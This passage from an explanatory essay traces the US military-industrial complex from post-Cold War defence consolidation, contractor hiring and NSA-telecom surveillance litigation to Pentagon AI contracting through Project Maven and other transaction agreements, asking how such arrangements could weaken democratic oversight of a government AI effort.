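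Eugene Gholz, who had used Curtiss-Wright against the theory, and his colleague Harvey Sapolsky gave a different account of these years in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*. They argued that the industry still had too many factories and produced too many weapons. They blamed "Congress's pork barrel instincts", meaning its habit of spending public money to please local voters. Mergers had reduced the number of companies much more than the number of production lines.

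Their main example was Lockheed, which merged with Martin Marietta and then absorbed Loral. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, also by Sapolsky and Gholz and published in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the merged company still had all three of its aircraft lines open, in California, Texas and Georgia, and nearly as many defence workers as before. Kurth had charted the Georgia plant's contracts two decades earlier. Lockheed Martin did combine operations in its space business, where it also had commercial customers. The same managers ran both businesses, so the difference probably came from the customers. Closing a defence line meant a fight with Congress, and keeping it open cost the company little as long as the government paid.

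Other observers reported much the same. Eland (2001), in *Reforming a Defense Industry Rife with Socialism, Industrial Policy, and Excessive Regulation*, found that production capacity had fallen much less than one would expect in a country without a rival superpower. Thorpe went further, writing in *The American Warfare State* that Congress had failed to eliminate a single production line after the Soviet Union fell, although defence secretaries, military chiefs and presidents testified that the country no longer needed many of the weapons.

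So companies can disappear while the pressures Kurth described keep their factories open. But the production lines did not last forever. In a later article, Sapolsky and Gholz wrote that the country was at last ready to close most of the lines that politics and fear of a new Cold War had protected. By then, the threat those lines were built to meet had been gone for many years.

Congress found it easier to close government property than private production lines. *Defense Industrial Policy Myths* counts five rounds of base closures since the end of the Cold War. An independent commission drew up each list, and Congress had to accept or reject it whole, so no member could save a local base without trying to defeat the entire list. Congress created no similar commission for private production lines, which may be one reason those lines lasted longer.

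### The fall in defence spending

The Office of Management and Budget's historical tables show that national defence spending fell from about 6 percent of GDP in 1986 to about 3 percent in 1998. The share had been falling since Eisenhower's presidency, and The Republic of Agora (2024) puts it at 8 to 9 percent under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

Defence spending fell only from $273 billion in 1986 to $268 billion in 1998, while its share of the economy fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. Prices rose by more than a third in those years, so the money bought roughly a quarter less. The rest of the fall in share came from economic growth. If the defence budget had kept pace with inflation, its share would still have fallen to about 4 percent.

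A cut of a quarter is still large, and Congress made it against the pleas of the Pentagon and its contractors. This is strong evidence that the complex cannot hold spending at a given level regardless of what happens abroad. Congress had also cut the budget after the Vietnam War. Spending rose again after the attacks of September 2001, which also fits the view that threats drive it.

This evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that spending falls by less than the threat does. The Soviet Union ceased to exist, but three-quarters of the budget remained. Before the Second World War, Congress raised forces for a particular war and cut spending sharply when it ended. Thorpe argues that since 1945 policymakers have found a new justification each time an old threat receded. But the United States also took on new alliances and duties after 1945, and some of the remaining spending paid for those.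 Showing how much the complex added would require an estimate of what the country would have spent without it, and scholars have no agreed way to make one.

The historian and political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked why the American state did not grow even larger during the Cold War. His *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), which took its title from Lasswell's idea, argued that a garrison state did not form because Americans distrusted central government, the constitution divides power, and interest groups resisted taxes and controls. Presidents could not raise taxes as far as some of their advisers wanted. Proposals for universal military training failed, and Washington never planned the economy as a whole.

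The same distrust that limited the size of the military state also helped private companies take over weapons production from government arsenals, which gave the arms industry a permanent place in that state. If voters oppose a government-run AI programme, public money could similarly go to a private developer instead.

In 2021, for the sixtieth anniversary of the farewell address, Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argued that Eisenhower was wrong. Greenwalt has long worried more about the Pentagon's procurement system than about the power of contractors. He thinks slow budgeting and heavy regulation keep commercial companies out of defence work and leave the armed forces with old technology. The fall in spending gives him some support, since an industry that dominated the government would probably have prevented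 it. But rules that keep newcomers out also protect established contractors from competition, so a company can be very hard to replace even if it has little influence over the total budget.

### The Last Supper

In 1993 Secretary of Defence Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 leaders of the arms industry to dinner. Norman Augustine, a guest who ran Martin Marietta, called it the Last Supper. He later recalled that Perry used a graph to show them that the country had more defence companies than its shrinking budget could support. Perry said some would go out of business and encouraged the others to merge. The Pentagon would not choose the mergers, but it would pay part of the cost of restructuring, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs".

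Melman might have seen the dinner as a head office telling its divisions to combine and offering to pay. But Mullins thinks the dinner has received far too much credit and blame. She argues that the industry would have consolidated anyway, because budgets were falling, foreign competition was growing and companies throughout American manufacturing were merging under similar pressures. The Pentagon may have sped up the consolidation and helped some mergers avoid the antitrust scrutiny they needed.

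Mullins also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 537 industries. The number that sold at least 10 percent of their output to defence, directly or through other companies, rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985. This is better evidence of dependence on defence spending than the record of 1961.

In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020), the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan measured how the mergers affected procurement. They compared markets for different kinds of military goods, since the mergers had concentrated some markets more than others. Where concentration rose, the Pentagon made more of its purchases without competition or after receiving only one bid. It also used more contracts that reimburse a company's costs, which leave the government with more of the risk of going over budget. But Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in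 the cost of major weapons.

They inferred that the government's power as the main buyer had stopped the merged firms from raising prices. Sapolsky and Gholz, in *Defense Monopoly* (1999), had also argued that concentration did not threaten the Pentagon's efficiency, although they thought the firms' political leverage kept the market from deciding which factories should close. The government could also block a merger. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed abandoned the deal.

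These results favour the view that the state dominates its contractors, at least on price, but they may not carry over to AI. A maker of fighter aircraft cannot sell them to the public if the Pentagon offers too little, whereas a frontier AI developer has millions of other customers and can afford to refuse a low offer. It would be in an arms maker's position only if a national project restricted its commercial sales. Mergers among suppliers also harm the government in ways besides price. With five large companies left, officials dissatisfied with one had few others to turn to.

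### Officials who joined contractors

Eisenhower's speechwriters had worried about retired officers on contractors' payrolls, and Congress still orders studies of the practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records and company data. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 major contractors in 2019 employed 1,718 senior or acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2014. Acquisition officials, who buy weapons and manage programmes, made up 94 percent of the total, which included 75 generals and admirals.

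Nearly all of these people worked for companies that make weapons. Raytheon employed 315 and Northrop Grumman 289, while four suppliers of mainly commercial goods and services employed ten or fewer each. One of them, the medical supplier McKesson, received $2.7 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2019. Former officials are apparently most useful to firms that sell things only the government buys.

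The 1,718 officials made up only about 0.11 percent of the companies' workforces and less than 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 such officials who left the Pentagon in those years. Neither percentage is a good measure of their influence, because a single former programme manager may know more about the next contract than thousands of factory workers. An earlier GAO report found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006, but the two counts covered different numbers of companies, so they do not show a trend.

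Ten of the companies undercounted their former officials, reporting 816 to GAO, which found 1,149. The Pentagon's inspector general does not track how many people break the rules on employment after government service. One official sought a job at Amazon while working on a large cloud-computing contract, failed to disclose the negotiations and made false statements about them, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

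GAO did not examine whether the hiring changed any contract. It noted that both sides can benefit, since companies gain knowledge of the Pentagon and officials find it easier to deal with people who understand their work.

Studies of political connections come closer to measuring an effect. Agca and Igan (2023) studied a sudden increase in defence spending and found that firms that lobbied received contracts about a third larger than firms that did not. The difference appeared mainly among firms less able to do the work efficiently, and where contracts received less scrutiny. Their data could not establish that lobbying caused the difference. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) were better able to isolate cause because they used campaign contributions in close elections, where chance plays a large part in who wins. They found that firms with political influence won more and larger contracts,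 faced weaker competition and oversight, and renegotiated terms successfully. Their data covered contracts from across the federal government, so the result is not specific to defence.

### Weapons, budgets and wars

Influence over individual contracts can be expensive without adding much to total defence spending. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, estimated that Congress added at least $10 billion a year of "things we don't want, things we don't need". *Hard Coals Make Bad Law* (1988) quotes him, along with a budget official who thought the figure too low. Ten billion dollars was less than 4 percent of the $273 billion the United States spent on defence in 1986.

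Korb counted only what Congress forced on the Pentagon. He left out weapons that the services requested on a contractor's advice or to keep a production line busy. Nobody has a reliable figure for those, so 4 percent is a low estimate of the complex's effect on the budget. But most of the studies that found an effect looked at particular contracts, factories or districts. Political party, public opinion and events abroad explained more in studies of the whole budget.

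The case is weakest for war itself. Share-price evidence in Rosen's collection suggests that investors during the Vietnam War expected peace to raise profits. Arms makers may gain from preparing for war, but most businesses sell to civilians, and a long war can bring them higher taxes and inflation.

Thorpe proposes a less direct connection that doesn't require anyone to want a war. A president once had to ask Congress for an army before he could fight, so legislators could refuse at the start. Since Congress began to pay for large permanent forces, presidents have been able to order military action with the forces they already have. She cites President Clinton's use of force in Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo without Congress's permission. Other changes since 1945, such as nuclear weapons and permanent alliances, also strengthened the president, and her evidence cannot separate their effects from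 those of the defence budget. Her argument would apply to advanced AI if the security agencies had it running before Congress decided how they could use it, because the president would already have that system even if legislators refused to fund the next one.

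## How contracting and secrecy weakened democratic control, 1962 to 2017

Studies of lobbying measure how much a firm gets of what it wants from the government. They have little to measure when an agency and a firm want the same thing from the outset and both prefer to keep it secret, because the firm need not lobby and no rival bidder complains. Voters can lose more control through such an arrangement than through an overpriced aircraft, because the agency gets its work done by a company to which much of public law does not apply, while official secrecy protects the company.

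### What a government must do itself

In July 1961, six months after Eisenhower's farewell address, President Kennedy asked for a review of the government's use of research contractors, which his budget director, David Bell, led. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, states that federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year before the Second World War to an expected $12.4 billion in fiscal year 1963. Organisations outside the government did about 80 percent of the work. In 1958 military sales made up 5 percent of General Motors' business but 99.2 percent of the Martin Company's, so the government and at least some aircraft firms depended equally on each other.

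Bell and his co-signers, including McNamara, approved of this partnership but insisted that some functions "should under no circumstances be contracted out". They said full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress had to decide what research to do, who would do it, when, and at what cost, then supervise the work and judge the results. They admitted that the Defense Department in particular had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do the work of senior officials.

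The report also explained how officials could come to depend on experts whose advice they could not judge, as Eisenhower had feared. The government paid its scientists and managers less than contractors paid theirs, which drew away the people who could have judged it. A series of contracts, each sensible by itself, could therefore leave an agency unable to manage its own programmes. Kennedy (1962) released the report with letters urging Congress to raise federal pay.

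Lawyers now call the work that officials must do themselves an "inherently governmental function". A 1998 law defines it as a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* describes what this covers. Contractors may not command troops, conduct foreign relations or commit the United States to a course of action. But the definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice or recommendations, which is where Bell had seen the danger. Contractors may help prepare budgets and plan purchases, and may serve as technical advisers to the boards that choose between bidders.

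The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted a contractor to write, administer and grade the licensing tests for reactor operators and to recommend who should pass. GAO accepted the plan because detailed guidelines left the contractor no discretion and officials would make the final decision. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's engineers could probably draft the options for a military programme and report on how well each one worked, as long as an official chose between them. The official's ability to choose differently would depend on how much the agency knew without the developer's help.

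The rule is also hard to enforce. The main procurement regulation calls its definition "a policy determination, not a legal determination". Courts have dismissed some challenges because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they could not show the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. Presidents can also change what the category covers. Bill Clinton declared air traffic control inherently governmental in 2000, and George W. Bush removed that wording in 2002.

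The government did try to reverse some of this erosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Sourcing Policy* records that by 2009 the White House budget office was worried that agencies might lose control of their missions by relying too much on contractors. In 2011 the office told agencies to keep enough expertise among their own staff to control any critical work they contracted out, and to take back functions that contractors should not be performing. Bell had asked for something close to this half a century earlier, but it was again a policy that outsiders could probably not enforce in court.

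### A stronger state with fewer checks

Jon Michaels, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Constitutional Coup* (2017) that privatisation damages the separation of powers within the executive branch. Michaels (2018) explained in *You're So Vain, You Probably Think This Book's About You* that three groups had shared power over the agencies since the 1940s. The president's appointees led the agencies, civil servants with secure jobs could resist unlawful or partisan orders, and members of the public could take part in most decisions.

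Contracting weakens the two groups that restrain the appointees, civil servants and the public. Civil servants can usually object to an order without losing their jobs, but a contractor who objects may lose the next contract. Pojanowski's *Introduction to Book Symposium* summarises the argument that contractors also face lighter regulation and work less openly, which gives the public less to object to. The Freedom of Information Act, for instance, gives citizens a right to request records from federal agencies but not from private companies. Michaels concluded that contracting concentrates power among agency heads and the firms they pay.

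The company also escapes some restraints. A business that mistreats its customers normally risks losing them to a competitor or paying them damages, but a company acting for the government may be able to keep its conduct secret or claim legal immunity. Michaels wrote in *Sovereigns, Shopkeepers, and the Separation of Powers* that joining state and commercial power can undermine markets, enlarge the state's power, or do both.

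Michaels's account depends on civil servants who resist. In the iron triangle, career officials have their own reasons to want a programme to grow and may cooperate with the contractor without any pressure from above. Michaels could answer that secure employment at least makes an objection possible. He did not tie the problem to one party. He wrote most of the book expecting Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 election and keep running government like a business.

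The political scientist Linda Weiss argued that similar arrangements increased the state's capacity, because they gave agencies technology they could not have developed alone. In *America Inc.?* (2014), she argued that American national security agencies had built much of the country's lead in technology through hybrids, bodies that combine public and private resources so closely that they are neither clearly public nor clearly private. In-Q-Tel, for example, is a private non-profit company that the CIA set up in 1999 to invest in young technology firms whose products the intelligence agencies might use. Weiss traced such arrangements to the same distrust of central government that Friedberg had described.

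Weiss and Michaels disagree less than they seem to, because Weiss asked what the state could do and Michaels asked who could stop it. Michaels also thought that privatisation produced a powerful state, which he called "dangerously potent". In-Q-Tel can serve the CIA well and still be harder for a citizen to examine than a CIA office. If both are right, a fused AI effort could make the government more capable while giving Congress and the courts less control over it. Officials are in charge in both accounts, which counts against the fear that companies would simply take over.

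### The telephone companies and the National Security Agency

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order for wiretapping inside the country. Customers could also sue a telephone company that helped the government without a court order or a written government certification that the law didn't require one. The threat of damages gave the companies' lawyers a reason to ask for one of these documents, and so made the companies a check on the agency.

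Classification kept Congress from overseeing the programme effectively. The administration briefed only a few senior members, who could not discuss it with their staff. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to evaluate what he had heard. He had what Lasswell called authority without control. Secrecy also prevented customers from putting pressure on phone companies. Qwest, a regional telephone company, refused to hand over its customers' call records, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Customers of other companies could not switch to one with stricter rules, because they did not know that any company had received such a request.

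The New York Times exposed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush then acknowledged a "terrorist surveillance program" and said it covered only international communications. Customers believed the companies had given the NSA access to nearly everything that passed through their networks, and they filed dozens of lawsuits. The best known was *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's 2006 order describes the customers' main evidence, three internal documents from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician. Klein said they showed how the company had installed a surveillance system for the NSA at a building in San Francisco. Official secrecy had not stopped the documents from getting out, but AT&T claimed they contained trade secrets, and the court kept them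 from the public under seal.

AT&T also argued that the customers lacked standing because they could not prove that anyone had intercepted their own messages. It added that their complaint should have stated that the company had received no government certification, though only the company and the government could know whether a secret certification existed.

The government then joined the case and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security. The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians who died in an air force bomber crash. The justices did not read the accident report before upholding the air force's refusal to produce it. The report, which the air force declassified decades later, described maintenance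 failures and contained little that looked like a military secret. In Hepting, according to the Sun Journal, the government argued that revealing any cooperation could expose AT&T's staff and buildings to attack. Only the government can claim this privilege, so AT&T could not have used it without the government's help.

Walker refused to dismiss the case in July 2006. *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case* (Aftergood, 2006) called the decision a rare judicial denial of a state secrets claim. Walker reasoned that the government had already admitted too much for the programme's existence to count as a secret. CBS News reported that he also found that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal. But a federal court in Chicago dismissed a similar suit over call records, in a ruling posted by the privacy group EPIC. The judge found that the customers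 had adequately alleged standing, but the state secrets privilege kept them from proving it because nobody had officially confirmed or denied that the companies handed over records. People could therefore sue only over the part of the surveillance that the president had chosen to acknowledge.

Congress ended the suits against the companies in July 2008. The Senate passed the FISA Amendments Act by 69 votes to 28, and section 802 of the act gave retroactive immunity to companies that had helped. According to the appeals court's opinion, in FindLaw's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that one of five conditions held, unless the certification lacked substantial evidence. One condition was that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and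 that it had been "determined to be lawful". The law did not specify who had to make this determination, and it did not require the activity to actually be lawful.

Another of the five conditions was that the company had not helped at all. When the attorney general declared that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to review the papers in private and could not reveal which condition applied, so customers could lose their case without learning whether their telephone company had helped.

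The Senate intelligence committee had defended immunity by arguing that intelligence depends on private companies, which might refuse lawful requests if they had to fight lawsuits over past ones. The argument is serious, because a company asked for help just after a terrorist attack can't easily test the president's legal claims, and the government is arguably the proper defendant. It also shows that Congress protected the companies because the agencies could not do the work without them.

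Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and the appeals court upheld the law in December 2011 in a ruling that covered 33 suits. The court found that the law did not violate the constitutional powers of Congress or the courts, or the customers' right to due process, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011).

Congress had left suits against the government intact, so in principle the customers could still get a ruling on the surveillance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* describes one such suit. Walker dismissed it in 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, and the appeals court revived it in 2011. EFF's *Jewel Excerpts of Record Vol. 1* (2019) shows that by the time the case returned to the appeals court in 2019, the customers had filed a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector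 general and a statement from Edward Snowden, who had revealed many of the agency's programmes. They lost again in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, fourteen years after they had sued. No court ever decided whether the surveillance of these customers had been legal.

### Controls that worked

Congress has sometimes examined a partnership between an agency and its contractors and changed it. In 1941 the Senate created a committee under Senator Harry Truman of Missouri to investigate waste and fraud in defence production. The committee visited plants and camps, questioned executives and officials in public, and published its findings during the war. It had the power to call witnesses and was independent of both the army and its contractors. In 1943 it reported that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary in Ohio had delivered defective aircraft engines and that army inspectors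 had approved them.

Secrecy limited Truman's success in a way that matters for AI. When his investigators began asking about large, unexplained spending on what was in fact the atomic bomb project, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him in June 1943, told him the project was secret and asked him to leave it alone. Truman agreed, so the most effective investigator in Congress stayed away from one of the largest weapons programmes of the war.

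The Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976, went further into secret matters. It exposed an earlier version of the telephone companies' arrangement, Operation SHAMROCK, in which three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. When the companies grew nervous in 1947, Secretary of Defence James Forrestal assured them that they would not be prosecuted. The committee published the companies' names over the administration's objections. Congress then passed the 1978 surveillance law, and both chambers set up permanent intelligence committees.

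The people whose telegrams the government had read gained less from the exposure. When Vietnam War protesters sued, a federal judge let their claim over SHAMROCK proceed because Congress had already revealed so much. An appeals court reversed his decision on state secrets grounds, according to the order in Hepting. The 1978 law shaped surveillance for more than two decades, but in 2001 the president bypassed it with help from another group of communications companies. The permanent committees that Congress had created to catch such surveillance knew too little about it to object.

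Laws on cost data let the government check a contractor's prices. In 1962, the year of the Bell Report, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act after contractors had repeatedly overcharged the government. According to the Brennan Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, the act required companies on larger contracts to certify that their cost and pricing data were accurate, complete and current, and let the Pentagon reduce the price if they were not. This requirement works best when officials have no other bid for comparison.

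Congress has since weakened the act. It raised the contract size at which the duty applies from $100,000 to $2 million, and bills in both chambers in 2025 included a rise to $10 million. TransDigm, which sells spare parts, kept 95 percent of its military contracts from January 2017 to June 2019 below the limit, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the high limit and other loopholes had helped it earn $20.8 million in excess profits. Congress also exempted commercial products, on the theory that public sales keep their prices fair, and then widened the exemption to cover items "of a type" that the public buys. The Army's licences for Maven, an AI system from Palantir that helps commanders analyse drone footage and other sensor data, fall under this exemption. So do many AI models sold to the public, although a version built for classified work may have no public price. Other transaction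 agreements, a faster kind of Pentagon contract, avoid the duty altogether.

The clearest reversal of secret cooperation came in 2015. In June 2013 Snowden, who worked for the NSA's contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls in bulk. Four months earlier the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that it affected them. The leaked order allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, to show that it was affected, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection was unlawful. The press had again made public what Congress's committees had not, this time with a document leaked by a contractor's employee.

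Congress had also set the law behind the programme to expire on 1 June 2015. The programme's supporters therefore needed a majority to keep it, whereas opponents of a weapons programme normally need a majority to end it. The supporters failed to get one, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies and required court approval for narrower requests. The monitoring of messages under the 2008 law continued.

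The NSA could also do without the records. A federal oversight board had reported in January 2014 that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress could put a similar expiry date on the legal authority for a fused AI effort, but letting that authority lapse would be much harder if the armed forces and intelligence agencies relied on the system every day.

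## How technology firms returned to military work, 2015 to 2026

Silicon Valley's early growth depended on military money. Fairchild Semiconductor made early silicon chips under defence contracts, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet. By the 2000s, however, the younger companies earned far more from consumers than the armed forces could offer, so the Pentagon was losing access to the best software. In 2013, Snowden disclosed that the government had been spying through the technology companies' own systems, which also turned much of Silicon Valley against it. From 2015, the Pentagon changed how it bought technology in order to win these companies back.

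### An office near Google

In April 2015 Secretary of Defence Ash Carter said at Stanford University that the Pentagon would open an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. The office was less than four miles from Google's headquarters and aimed to sign contracts in months instead of years. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats Carter's visit as a sign that power was already shifting towards the technology industry.

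As the only buyer of aircraft carriers, the Pentagon was used to setting the terms, but Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for the new office, said that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer". Start-ups also feared what the industry calls the valley of death, the wait between a successful prototype and a contract large enough to sustain the company. Dailey found a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016 that avoided this wait by letting the Pentagon take some prototypes straight into production. In about three years the office signed 104 contracts worth $354 million. The Pentagon then made the office permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name.

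### Maven and the Google protest

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a pilot programme in which Google, Palantir and other companies wrote software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, which led the company not to renew its contract. The programme survived because Palantir, Anduril (a maker of autonomous weapons), Amazon and later Anthropic carried on with the work.

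*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes how Maven now combines video footage with radar, infrared sensors, phone locations and social media posts, and helps commanders choose targets. American forces have used Maven to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The system has its own long-term funding in the defence budget, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the main system through 2029.

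Google also returned to military work, dropping its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025. At the end of that year, the Pentagon launched a platform built on Google's Gemini model. Nearly 1,000 Google employees signed an open letter in 2026 against using its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Google still signed an agreement that spring to put its AI on classified networks. Employee pressure is a restraint that arms makers rarely faced, but it apparently worked best when the company had little to lose by giving in.

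### Schmidt's commission and the cloud

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. More than 100 of its recommendations became law in 2021, with support from both parties. Schmidt pressed for more spending on military AI while his venture capital firm was investing in AI start-ups, and critics objected to the conflict of interest.

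Schmidt fits Eisenhower's description of a scientific-technological elite better than most scientists of 1961 did. He was an unelected expert who stood to gain from some of his advice. But Congress had asked for that advice and voted on it openly. Many officials already worried about China's progress in AI, so the number of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of his influence.

AI also needs large amounts of data and computing power. In 2018 the Pentagon conceded that its own systems were too disjointed to supply them and announced that it would rent computing from commercial data centres, known as cloud computing. In 2022 it gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared contract worth up to $9 billion. The intelligence agencies had signed a similar contract with those four companies and IBM in 2020, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Sharing the work among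 several companies lets officials give new work to a different one, but moving an existing system is harder because some of the software built around one company's cloud must be rebuilt.

### From pitch to production

The legal tool Dailey found is the other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most federal procurement rules. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s, and Congress extended them to the Pentagon's research agency in 1989 and later to the whole department. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets out the current rules for prototypes and production.

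Suppose the army wants software that summarises intelligence reports. It publishes the problem in a notice called a commercial solutions opening, and ten companies reply with short papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials judge each idea on its merits, without formal criteria fixed in advance, and may choose more than one. The Pentagon regards this as a competition even though no company has submitted a full bid.

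The army picks two companies and negotiates a prototype agreement with each. The two sides start from a blank page and bargain over everything, including who owns the software and what data the army may see. The law sets four conditions, of which the agreement must meet at least one:

- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
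- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

The first condition is easy for a technology company to meet, since even Microsoft counts as nontraditional. The definition of a prototype is also broad enough to include a pilot of commercial technology, so trying an existing AI model on army documents would probably qualify.

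The law lets the army give a company a production contract without inviting other bids if the company was chosen competitively to build the prototype and the army decides it completed the prototype successfully. The original notice need not have mentioned production. The eight companies that lost at the pitch stage have no right to compete for the larger contract, and neither does a newcomer with better software.

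The only competition therefore takes place when officials know least about the product. This is a particular problem for AI, because the best model at the time of the pitch may be out of date by the time production begins. Officials may hold a second competition, but the law does not require one.

A good argument for the shortcut is that ordinary contracts can take years, and some require a company to keep a separate accounting system for the government. Companies with plenty of commercial customers may refuse, which leaves the Pentagon with fewer bidders. Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's weapons buying under President Barack Obama, encouraged the shortcut in some cases but warned of sweetheart deals and contracts too poorly written to hold a company to account.

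Spending on other transaction agreements grew tenfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Only about $2 billion of the 2024 total went to production agreements. GAO also examined 18 weapon systems that began under such agreements and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly because those give officials a better view of costs. But the sample covered army missiles, air defence and space systems, and software may follow a different path. In March 2025 Secretary of Defence Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's software programmes.

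A production agreement does not guarantee that a company will receive its full value, and even a very large company can be replaced if it fails. The army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman reported that most soldiers who tried the headset had suffered at least one physical impairment. The army scaled the programme back but kept looking for a headset, and in 2025 Anduril replaced Microsoft as lead contractor.

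### What Congress and the public cannot see

The Pentagon must notify Congress of large agreements, but not always in advance. It must tell the defence committees 30 days before it signs a prototype agreement expected to cost more than $500 million. For a follow-on production agreement worth more than $100 million, the U.S. Code requires notice only when officials use their authority to make the agreement, so a committee that disapproved would have to stop a deal already under way.

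The Pentagon also sends Congress a yearly list of its other transaction agreements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the public cannot obtain these lists and that the agreements do not appear in USAspending, the usual database for looking up federal contracts. In ordinary procurement, rivals often expose a doubtful contract because they want it for themselves, but it is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an other transaction award in court.

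Pentagon officials do not systematically track which prototypes led to standard production contracts, so the $2 billion in production agreements is a minimum for the business that follows from prototypes. About half of the prototype money between 2021 and 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management organisation runs for the government. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) counted more than $24 billion in prototype awards to consortia over the previous three fiscal years. Federal data often list only the management organisation, which passes most of the money on to members.

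This makes it hard to tell who benefits. Toh and Ayoub state that most of the money has gone to the largest arms makers. GAO's figures for 2021 to 2024 show that four traditional contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, received $8.2 billion directly, or 13 percent of the total. They may have received much more through consortia, but the figures do not show those amounts.

The law lets GAO examine a company's records under agreements worth more than $5 million, but only if the company has had another agreement open to government audit in the previous year. An AI developer new to federal work could therefore take its first large agreement without GAO being able to examine its records.

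Officials may also know too little about the technology. In 2022 the Silicon Valley office reviewed how suppliers followed its guidelines for responsible AI. Companies had left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The Pentagon hired Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. In 2025 Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons. These examples come close to what the Bell Report warned of in 1962.

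### How much money is involved

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, found in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) that five of the largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had ceilings totalling at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. For example, the Pentagon had ordered only about $1 billion of work under its $9 billion cloud contract when Toh and Ayoub wrote.

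Toh and Ayoub used procurement records to measure revenue. Among the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in fiscal year 2025, Anduril had grown fastest since 2016, by a median of 143 percent a year, and Palantir came fifth with 54 percent. A company that starts from almost nothing can easily double its sales, so they also compared each company with the 20 contractors nearest to it in size when it first passed $10 million. Palantir and Anduril also far outgrew those companies. Classified contracts do not appear in the records, so the real totals are probably higher.

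The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. In the last fiscal year, more than $5.8 billion was set aside for the firms' combined defence work, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

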